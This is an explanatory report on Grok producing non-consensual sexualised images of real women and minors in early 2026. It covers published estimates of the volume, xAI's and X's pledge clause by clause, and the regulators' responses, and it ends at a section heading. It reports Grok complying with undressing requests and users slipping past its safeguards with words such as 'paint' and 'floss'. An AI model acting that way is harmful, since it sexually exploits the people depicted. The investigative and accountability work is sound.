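# Sexualised deepfakes on Grok: xAI's January 2026 pledge and what was found in June 2026

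## Grok's image tools, their owners and the terms used

On 11 June 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Grok.com, the website of the AI chatbot Grok, still hosted sexual images of famous women that users had made without the women's consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered the findings the next day. In January, the social network X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, had promised to stop the chatbot from making such images of real people. Later in June, *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (Lee, 2026) summarised an article from The Information, a technology news site, in which two former xAI employees said pornography and other sexual uses made up more than half of Grok's traffic. Gruber (2026), who quotes the article itself, gives the wording as "well over half".

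Both reports are easy to misread. Grok is available through several services, some of which publish the pictures they make and some of which keep them private. Its owner allows sexual pictures of imaginary people but forbids pornographic pictures of real people.

### Real people and invented ones

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person in something that did not happen. The fullest public account of Grok's image tools is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which resulted from an investigation under the Canadian law on how businesses handle personal information. The commissioner adopts a wider definition of deepfakes that includes fictional people and things. The narrower definition is more useful for Grok because the complaint is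 that the images show recognisable people.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes both leaked private photos and AI-generated images. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of minors, and many laws include AI-generated images in this category. Nudification is the use of AI to edit a photo of a clothed person so that they appear naked or barely dressed. The definition includes "barely dressed" because the edits that first made Grok notorious put women in bikinis and underwear.

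A sexual image of an invented adult differs from all of these because it shows no real person whose consent could be missing. Whether a company should allow such images is a question about pornography in general. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has defended them. According to IBTimes UK, he said Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", on the model of R-rated films. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada records that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". The company's rules therefore distinguish invented people from real ones, but "pornographic" is narrower than "sexual", and it is not obvious that the ban covers a picture of a colleague in a bikini.

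It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an image depicts a real person. A photorealistic picture of an unknown woman may be entirely synthetic or based on a private person's uploaded photo, and the picture alone doesn't show which. WIRED ran into this difficulty when, alongside the celebrities, it found fully explicit videos of women who, in IBTimes UK's words, "appeared to be" synthetic. The traffic estimate has a related weakness, because it counts pornographic images and adult role-play chats together without separating those that involve real people from those that don't.

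The commissioner observed that the terms of use do not seem to forbid sexual deepfakes of people who have consented. But xAI and X Corp., which runs X, both acknowledged that they have no process for finding out whether anyone has consented, so neither can apply a rule that depends on consent when a user types a request. The software can instead try to detect whether the person depicted is real and whether they are an adult.

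### Who owns Grok and X

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. He had owned X, formerly Twitter, since October 2022. On 28 March 2025, the separate holding companies of xAI and X became subsidiaries of a new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. SpaceX, the rocket company of which Musk is chief executive, acquired that parent on 2 February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called the deal unconventional. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that it left the corporate structures of xAI and X Corp. unchanged.

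Musk controlled the companies on every side of these transactions. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June ahead of its stock-market listing, recast the company's past accounts to include xAI and X, on the ground that the mergers were between entities under common control. It also told investors that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. His remarks about what Grok is "supposed" to allow are therefore those of the person who controls its owner. SpaceX went public on 12 June, one day after WIRED published its findings and the Canadian commissioner released the results of the investigation.

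xAI has changed its name twice since. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, and on 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) attributes the second change to President Donald Trump's call to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the end of October, the company's legal terms gave its name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Nearly everything journalists and regulators have written about the images uses "xAI", so that remains the least confusing name.

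One picture can involve both companies, because xAI supplies the model and X Corp. supplies the platform on which the picture appears. The January pledge is the set of restrictions on images of real people that X's safety account announced on 14 January 2026. It came from the platform, although the software belongs to xAI.

### Three ways to use Grok

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada treats Grok as three separate services. They use the same image models, but different companies operate them, and who can initially see an image depends on the service.

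| Service | Who operates it | How a person uses it | Who can see the image at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | X Corp. | Through a chatbot built into X, with an X account | The user alone, unless the user shares its link |
| @Grok account | xAI | By tagging the account in a thread on X | Everyone who can see the thread |
| Standalone Grok | xAI | On Grok.com or in the Grok app | The user alone, unless the user shares its link |

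The @Grok account works differently from Grok's other image tools. xAI told the commissioner that it is in many ways "like any other user account on X", and it looks that way to users, who reply to a photo, tag @Grok, type a request and get the finished image as another reply. Nobody has to decide separately to publish it. In Prism's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, contrasts this with older nudification apps, whose users left the social network, made the picture elsewhere, downloaded it and came back to share it. With @Grok, the picture appears in the replies of the woman it shows, where, Pfefferkorn says, "you can guarantee that [the victim] will see it".

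xAI did not think this difference called for separate study. It had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written review of the risks to people's personal information, for Grok in general but not for @Grok. Its explanation to the commissioner was that the account involves no new data processing and merely offers another way to use two existing services at once, the making of an image and the posting of it. As a description of the software this is fair, and the commissioner accepted it. But the posting is where much of the harm comes from. An image that one person keeps on a private page and an image that hangs under the victim's own holiday photo may come from identical computation, and the commissioner was right to want a separate assessment.

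The term "private" also needs care, because an image on standalone Grok gets its own web address once the user chooses to share it, and anybody with that address can open the image. If the user then posts the address on X, the image is as public as any other. WIRED's reporters could examine Grok.com only through public links, and they went through hundreds of them. They could not see images that users had not shared, and IBTimes UK adds that the site hides when users made their images.

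Outsiders can collect and count @Grok's replies, so there are numerical estimates for X. There are hardly any for standalone Grok, which is closed, so nobody outside xAI can measure how much of the abuse happens there. When the commissioner asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful or non-consensual deepfakes on standalone Grok, the company said it had no reliable way to produce one. Standalone Grok also has a smaller audience than X, at least in Canada, where X Corp. reported about 8.8 million "monetizable" daily users in April 2025 and xAI reported about 1.3 million users in February 2026.

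### The image tools from August 2024 to December 2025

Grok began as a text chatbot. In August 2024 it started generating images with Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, but only on X. In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, which it also added to standalone Grok.

The @Grok account followed in March 2025. At first it could generate pictures only from a written description. About a month later, according to the commissioner, xAI let users tell @Grok to edit existing images. From then on, anyone on X could ask for a change to a photo and have the result appear in the thread.

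Within weeks, people were using Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted. Maiberg (2025) reported this in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, published by the news site 404 Media on 6 May. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed it first. According to Newcombe, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Grok refused requests for complete nudity, but a user who wrote "remove her clothes" under a photo got back a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, usually in the thread itself and occasionally through a link to a separate chat. The number of people making such requests was still small, apparently dozens.

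After the 404 Media article, Grok began to answer these requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Around the turn of the year, the same sort of request was working again. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* says its writer at first took the headlines for old news. The evidence from May consists of screenshots and a handful of reporters' observations, so it does not show how often Grok complied or refused. It does establish that the companies had public notice of the problem more than seven months before it became a crisis.

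In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which makes videos as well as images, and introduced it on all three services. On 23 and 24 December, pictures on X gained an "Edit Image" button, including pictures that belonged to other users. Clicking it took the user to Grok.com to edit the picture, and the user could then download the result or post it on X.

Within days users were flooding @Grok with requests to undress women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that it publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada links the flood of requests to the new button. The link is plausible but less direct than it sounds, because the button sent people to standalone Grok, where images are private at first, whereas the concerns arose mainly from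 @Grok, which had been able to edit photos since the spring. Perhaps the button did most of its harm by showing every user of X that any photo on the site could be altered.

### How a model edits a photo and keeps the face

An image generator trains on a very large number of captioned pictures until it can produce a picture that fits a given text. Many generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the text. Others build the picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. In both designs, when the prompt is only text, the model has to supply the face. It invents one if the prompt asks for a woman on a beach, and it can draw a likeness of a named film star only because its training pictures included plenty of that star.

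When a user asks the model to edit a photo, software converts the photo into numbers, which the model processes together with the instruction. Such models are often trained on pairs of before-and-after pictures, so that they learn to change what the instruction mentions and reproduce everything else.

Inpainting is a simple way to preserve a face through this process. The software marks out one region, such as the clothes, and the model redraws only that region, leaving the face unchanged. A model that redraws the whole picture must also redraw the face, and small errors around the eyes or jaw are enough to make the person look like someone else. The commissioner does not describe how Grok Imagine works internally, but says that it edited images better than Aurora did, particularly in preserving the likeness of the person in the original photo.

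For most purposes this is a clear improvement. Someone who wants a new background behind a family portrait wants the family to look the same. But in a nudified picture it does harm by preserving the victim's face, which an employer or a classmate can recognise. The original photo doesn't show what is under the clothes, so the model makes up a plausible body from what it has learned of other bodies. The commissioner held that such a picture is still the victim's personal information, even though what it shows is false, because it appears to be about a specific individual. The harms the commissioner lists, including lost jobs and sexual blackmail, do not depend on the picture being accurate.

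Image editing also puts more people at risk. A generator that works from text alone mostly endangers famous people, because it must be trained on many pictures of a face before it can draw it. An editing tool needs only one photo, so anyone who has ever appeared in a picture online can become a victim, including people who never posted one themselves. The two kinds of abuse also require different checks. A list of celebrities' names may catch a request for a film star, but it does not help when a user uploads a neighbour's holiday photo and mentions no name.

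### Spicy mode

Grok Imagine has a setting called Spicy, which permits more sexual output. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes several deliberately provocative features, including Spicy and a flirtatious avatar that strips on command. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* distinguishes Spicy, which lets users generate sexually explicit images and videos, from the "Unhinged" mode that news stories often mention alongside it. Unhinged gives the chatbot a combative personality and is unrelated to image generation.

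PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the milder terms SpaceX used for its investors, describing such modes as "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". Few people would guess from this that nudity was involved. But the same filing also lists "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the risks, as IBTimes UK notes, so SpaceX had recognised that a mode for invented adults might produce pictures of real people.

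A safeguard is any technical check that is supposed to keep a forbidden image from being made, shown or kept online. The mode makes safeguards much harder to get right. A company that bans all nudity only has to recognise it, but one that allows nudity for imaginary adults must also work out whether the person is imaginary and whether they are an adult, often from a photorealistic picture and a vague prompt. Pfefferkorn told Business Insider that without a hard line a company gets "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

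Nudification on Grok began before Spicy mode. In May 2025, two months before xAI introduced Grok Imagine, users asked @Grok in ordinary public threads to undress women. Grok already refused full nudity, but it produced images of women in underwear and bikinis, which a ban on nudity would not have stopped.

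## How many sexualised images Grok made in January 2026

Requests built up over about a week. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they started to investigate on 28 December, when they learned that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Conger and colleagues report in the New York Times that @Grok had generated 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it generated more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

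Many of the requests were blunt. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes how Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she found strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed Grok would refuse, but it complied. xAI and X Corp. later told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some may have done so, but Reuters also saw a user write "Put her into a very transparent mini-bikini" under a young woman's photo, and Grok replaced her clothes with a flesh-coloured two-piece.

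Several outside groups tried to count the sexualised images Grok made. They used different dates and definitions of "sexualised", and Reuters counted requests while the others counted images. The main counts cover only what @Grok posted publicly on X. When the commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made, X Corp. gave only the number of posts it had removed after reports from Canadian users.

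### Three million images or 1.8 million

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in the 11 days from 29 December. It used an AI model to classify them, counting an image as sexualised if it was a photorealistic depiction of a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it showed sexual fluids.

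CCDH put 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures, or 65%, in this category, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling that share up to the full total gives an estimate of 3,002,712 images over 11 days, or roughly 273,000 a day and 190 a minute.

Sampling error hardly affects the estimate. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on a share of 65% is about two-thirds of a percentage point, or some 30,000 images. Errors by the AI model matter more. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged pictures that fit the definition, with recall (R), the share of fitting pictures that the model flags. The formula is 2PR/(P + R). If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out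 and the total is about right. But F1 would also be 95% if recall were perfect and precision were 90.5%, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. With those two values swapped, it would be 3.3 million.

The definition is also broad enough to include an ordinary picture of a man in swimming trunks, although Red Hot Cyber calls the 3 million images "sexually explicit". Other images in the sample were far more explicit, including some of women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape.

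Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure from nearly the same total number of images. They took their total, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The article links to Grounding DINO, a tool that finds objects in pictures, and to OpenAI's moderation service, which flags sexual and violent content. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

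The difference in dates explains little of the gap between the two estimates. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualised, the total would still be about 2.9 million. The newspaper counted only women, but that explains only part of the gap. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that women made up 81% of the people whom Grok showed in minimal attire. If the same share applied to CCDH's 65%, sexualised images of women would make up 53% of all images, still well above the newspaper's 41%.

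Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the two groups defined a sexualised image differently. CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, whereas the newspaper used a model to judge whether each picture was sexual and described its estimate as conservative. The 1.8 million figure is therefore the safer estimate for clearly sexual pictures of women, and 3 million is a reasonable estimate for photorealistic pictures of anyone in revealing clothes or a sexual pose.

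CCDH is a campaigning group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk's appeal was pending in January. A newspaper using its own method reached an estimate of the same order of magnitude, which makes CCDH's estimate more credible. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The lower of the two Grok estimates is about forty times that number of videos, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a bikini edit.

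### Why another count found 6,700 an hour

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, found that over one day, from 5 to 6 January, @Grok posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or that undressed someone. Her count appears in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star.

Oh's figure is far below the 11,400 an hour implied by CCDH's estimate. A stricter definition of "sexualised" doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Oh put 85% of Grok's images in that category, against CCDH's 65%. If the 85% applies to the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in total. The same calculation for the other two counts shows where the estimates differ.

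| Count | Period | All images per hour | Share sexualised | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 17,500 | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues (women only) | 31 December to 8 January | 20,400 | 41% | 8,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 7,900 | 85% | 6,700 |

Oh's hourly count of images of any kind was less than half of either of the other two. Her collection probably missed part of what @Grok posted, though this is a guess, because Bloomberg's report doesn't describe how she gathered the images. She may instead have picked a quiet day, since output varied from day to day and an average over nine or 11 days hides that variation. But 6 January was also the day Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the platform's history. If her collection was incomplete, 6,700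 an hour is too low, and the share of 85% may also be off, because the images she did find may not have been typical.

Oh also compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such pictures, which averaged 79 new ones an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes 79 as the total for all five, which would make Grok's output about 85 times their combined output. Bloomberg's wording could also mean 79 per site, which would make it about 17 times.

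Reuters examined only a ten-minute period, around midday US Eastern Time on 2 January, and counted 102 attempts to have Grok edit photos of people so that they appeared to be wearing bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of these and partly with seven more, together a little over a quarter of the attempts.

That pace works out to about 600 such requests an hour, far too few to account for thousands of images. Reuters evidently saw only a small part of the traffic, and it said that it could not determine the full scale. Its tally is more useful for estimating roughly how often requests succeeded, because the other counts start from pictures Grok had already made and so leave out refusals. Most of the requests also disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected posts days later would have missed them.

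### Images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,300, or 0.8% of its estimated total of 3 million sexualised images. AI Forensics found that 2% of Grok's images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this figure includes children in ordinary clothes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

On 2 January, AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that @Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. It did not filter them by content. It then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they were in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. People appeared in 94% of the images, and 55% of those images showed someone in minimal attire. That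 is about 52% of the whole sample, although the AI Forensics report's summary gives 53%. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

The 2% amounts to about 400 images. Bouchaud went through them by hand and found 30 that showed young, sometimes very young, women or girls wearing very little, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in the wider group of 400 looked younger than five. Most of the other examples began with a teenager posting a picture of herself and asking Grok for a harmless edit, such as showing her as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexual versions in the replies.

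The fairest comparison is therefore between 30 images in 20,000, or 0.15%, and CCDH's 101 in 20,000, or 0.5%. CCDH's figure is more than three times as high, which is too big a difference to be due to chance. The dates may explain some of it, since most of AI Forensics' period fell before the surge that began on 31 December. CCDH also counted sexual poses and fluids, not just clothing.

The two counts also treat age differently. AI Forensics' group includes people who look 18 and may be adults. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. It also excluded an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style images of children from the 23,000.

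The estimate of 23,000 is much less precise than the one for all sexualised images because the sample contained only 101 cases. By chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's widely repeated rate of one such image every 41 seconds is calculated correctly, but it implies more precision than the sample supports. AI Forensics did not claim that its collection was exhaustive or representative of other periods, so its 2% should not be applied to the 4.6 million images to estimate 92,000 pictures of minors.

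### How many images lacked consent

None of these counts specifically measures non-consensual images. CCDH did not look at prompts, so its count of 3 million includes both edits of real photos and images Grok generated from text alone. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the people shown had consented.

Some of the people shown had probably requested the images themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* observed that adult content creators seemed to be responsible for a sizeable part of the visible images. But a performer's profession doesn't show what she has agreed to. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that users had Grok put her in fetish outfits and contorted positions. She posted a notice that she did not consent to AI edits and tried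 blocking Grok, but neither worked.

Other evidence suggests that users mostly targeted other people. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Of these, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. These figures cover every kind of request, including plain questions, and at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Still, "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words in the image requests. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, examined 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January in *Grok’d*. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. CIR selected only requests for abusive images, so its figures describe who was targeted, not how common the abuse was.

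Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of AI Forensics' images, most often Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers. Bouchaud concludes that the great majority of the images probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. The collection that WIRED found in June, by contrast, showed famous women.

Most of the sexualised images were therefore probably edited pictures of real people who had not agreed to them. That would mean close to a million or more such images, but nobody has measured the number. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada repeated the published estimates but took no position on the precise volume of images.

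### The fall before the January pledge

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a second sample of @Grok's images, from 13 and 14 January, in which the share showing people in minimal attire was below 10%, down from about half in the sample from the turn of the year. X announced its pledge of new restrictions on 14 January, after the share had dropped, so the pledge cannot have caused the whole drop. AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the second sample, but a drop this large could occur by chance only if the sample were very small.

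X had already publicly limited @Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ on the date). Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but it would have reduced the share showing people in minimal attire only if paying users asked for different things. There is no obvious reason why they would have asked for bikinis so much less often.

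AI Forensics infers that X had put some safeguards in place. This fits the pledge's use of the past tense. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes X as stating that it had "implemented technological measures". The companies may have switched on some of these measures days before announcing them. The trend may also have been fading, as Indicator had predicted. A new filter better explains so steep a fall within two weeks, but the two samples alone cannot rule out a change in what users wanted.

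### More explicit images outside X

Most of the pictures on X showed people in bikinis or underwear, but users often made much more graphic material with Grok Imagine on standalone Grok. In early January WIRED reviewed about 1,200 links to Grok Imagine pictures and videos that users had shared. The material included photorealistic sexual videos, some with blood added and some apparently of famous women. According to heise online, Google could index a page once its creator had used the "share" button, and the creators apparently thought their pages were private.

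AI Forensics recovered and analysed about 800 items. Almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people engaged in sexual activity. AI Forensics describes the Grok Imagine material, which includes full nudity and sexual acts, as "vastly more explicit" than what @Grok posted on X.

That 10% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 0.5%, because the samples were collected differently. CCDH sampled at random from everything @Grok had posted, while the 800 items were only those that a user had chosen to share, whose links somebody had come across, and whose files were still retrievable. People may share their most extreme creations more readily than dull ones, or they may hide them. The links therefore show that standalone Grok could produce such material, but not that abuse of children was 20 times as common there.

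AI Forensics checked Grok again on 19 January, five days after the pledge. Desmarais reports that it analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That majority could include sexual pictures of invented adults, which xAI's rules allowed, so it is not a count of deepfakes. But the conversations also contained deepfakes of politicians and images of people the researchers suspected were minors, and AI Forensics reported these to the French authorities.

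## What xAI and X promised in January 2026

The first apology came from the chatbot, in a post from the @Grok account about the picture of two girls in sexualised clothing. The post begins "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025" and attributes the incident to "a failure in safeguards". Grok generated the post after a user asked for an apology, according to The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026). The Privacy Commissioner of Canada dates the post to 28 December, but the copy in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* is dated 1 January 2026, so 28 December is more likely the date of the picture only.

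A chatbot will write an apology for nearly anyone who asks. The post added that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues", but the model generated that sentence, and nothing in the post shows that an employee had approved it. On 2 January the @Grok account replied to another user that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". At first, journalists who contacted the company received only the words "legacy media lies" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). According to Social Media Today, Musk's early response was that anyone who made illegal images with Grok would face prosecution, which put the responsibility on users.

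### The paywall of 8 and 9 January

The first visible restriction was a paywall. Between Thursday 8 January and Friday 9 January, @Grok began answering non-subscribers with the message "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" and a link to subscribe, according to a CNN report published by KEYT. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that image generation on X had previously been free within daily limits.

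The paywall applied only to people who tagged @Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "Edit Image" button on X, and standalone Grok made pictures for free. A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office complained that X had merely turned a feature for making unlawful images "into a premium service", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

xAI later told the Canadian commissioner about another change on 8 January, which was probably more important. It said it had stopped @Grok from responding to prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. This could explain the fall in revealing images that AI Forensics had found by 13 and 14 January. The commissioner still considered the response too slow, because X Corp. had started its crisis protocol on 28 December and the technical measures took more than ten days to arrive.

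### The January pledge, clause by clause

On 14 January, hours before X announced the pledge, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This denial covered only nude images, so it did not address the picture of 28 December, which showed two girls in sexualised clothing. He added that Grok's operating principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state". Under that principle, local law determines what Grok may generate, regardless of what the person in the picture wants. Part of the pledge follows the same principle.

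X's safety account published the pledge that evening. It combined new restrictions with general statements about enforcement.

| Clause | Service | What it restricts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | @Grok account | Editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users | Everywhere |
| Subscription | @Grok account | Making or editing any image without a paid subscription | Everywhere |
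| Geoblock | @Grok account and Grok on X | Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, for all users | Only where it is illegal |
| X Rules | X | AI prompts and generated content that break X's rules | Everywhere |
| Removal | X | Posting CSAM, non-consensual nudity and other "high-priority" material | Everywhere |

In the editing clause, X says it has taken technical steps so that @Grok no longer allows "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing". The obvious purpose was to stop users from putting real people into such clothing, and DW described the measures as a way to prevent Grok from undressing real people. Read literally, though, the phrase could refer to photos of people already wearing bikinis.

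News reports disagreed about where the clause applied. Kurtenbach's report for the Associated Press said the ban on such edits applied only where they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, read the ban as worldwide. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* said it was unclear which abilities X had removed and which it had only geoblocked. The wording supports the worldwide reading, because the phrase "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" appears only in the sentence about generating images. However, the editing clause names only "the Grok account", while the geoblock clause lists "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" separately, so the editing clause does not cover the private chatbot inside X.

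The subscription clause does not forbid any kind of picture. X justified it by saying that people who abuse @Grok "can be held accountable", presumably because subscribers are easier to identify. That may deter some users, but it helps a victim only after someone has made the picture. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, raised the same objection to the whole announcement, writing that protection was "still being delivered after the abuse has already occurred".

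Geoblocking means withholding a feature from users in particular countries, usually by checking where their internet connection appears to be. Gizmodo considered this clause the biggest change, but its effect depends entirely on how each country's law treats pictures of people in swimwear. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual "intimate" images, which typically means nude ones, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Under that law, X would have no reason to block a bikini picture that a user makes in a private chat and never shares, because the picture is neither nude nor published.

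It is also uncertain whether "generate" includes editing. If it does, the clause stops users of Grok on X from undressing someone in a photo, but only where that is illegal. If it doesn't, no clause about making images covers those edits. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, took the new rules to mean that paying users in some parts of the world could still use private chats with Grok on X to undress people in photos.

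The enforcement clauses cover anything people post on X, however they made it. MobileSyrup's *X says it will finally stop letting Grok create undressed images* quotes X as saying that it removes "high-priority violative content", including CSAM and "non-consensual nudity", and that it reports accounts seeking CSAM to the police. X also declared "zero tolerance" for "unwanted sexual content", a much broader category. But the only adult material it named as a priority for removal was non-consensual nudity, although most of the pictures that caused the crisis showed women in bikinis or underwear.

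### Standalone Grok and the measures xAI described later

None of the clauses about making images covers standalone Grok. The Washington Times (2026) described the restriction as applying to the X version of the chatbot, and Huo reported that the standalone version had no restrictions. The clause on removing material concerns posts on X. If a user shares a Grok.com link to a picture, X can take down the post containing the link, but the pledge does not require anyone to delete the picture from Grok.com.

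This gap also affected people who did not mean to leave X, because X's "Edit Image" button sends them to Grok.com, which the editing clause does not cover. Kurtenbach reported that the button still worked for free users the morning after the announcement.

xAI gave the Canadian commissioner a more generous account. It said that on 14 January it had extended the block introduced for @Grok on 8 January to Grok on X and standalone Grok, for all users. If so, the company did more than X announced. Yet on 15 January Gizmodo had no trouble getting standalone Grok to make a picture of Musk in a bikini and then to remove the bikini.

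The two accounts may be partly compatible. The commissioner describes sexualised deepfakes as showing people in "sexually explicit situations", which a picture of someone in a bikini does not necessarily do. xAI could have meant to block explicit pictures of real people everywhere, while X geoblocked pictures of them in swimwear only where those were illegal. Even so, that would explain only the picture in a bikini and not the removal of the bikini.

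X Corp. also told the commissioner that it had issued stricter guidelines to its safety staff on 16 and 22 January. It did not explain what had changed.

### How officials responded

The British government welcomed the pledge. Ofcom, the communications regulator, called it a "welcome development" but continued the formal investigation it had opened that week. Ofcom had said earlier in the week that platforms could protect people in Britain without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content. A geoblock fits that approach, since a national regulator has little say over other countries.

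California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation hours before X published the pledge, and urged xAI to ensure there would be no further harassment. The Canadian commissioner's office said it would take the company's announcement into account and opened its two complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January.

Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok before the pledge, on 10 and 11 January respectively, and were the first countries to restrict it. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia intended to keep its block until xAI had proper safeguards in place. The Philippines blocked Grok after the pledge, on 16 January, under its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

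All three blocks were short. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI committed to removing specific tools over child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia followed on 1 February. According to Social Media Today, the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks applied to the separate Grok app, which the January pledge barely covered. Both governments may have accepted assurances that went beyond the public announcement, or they may have judged that the worst was over.

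### The March paywall and the April statement

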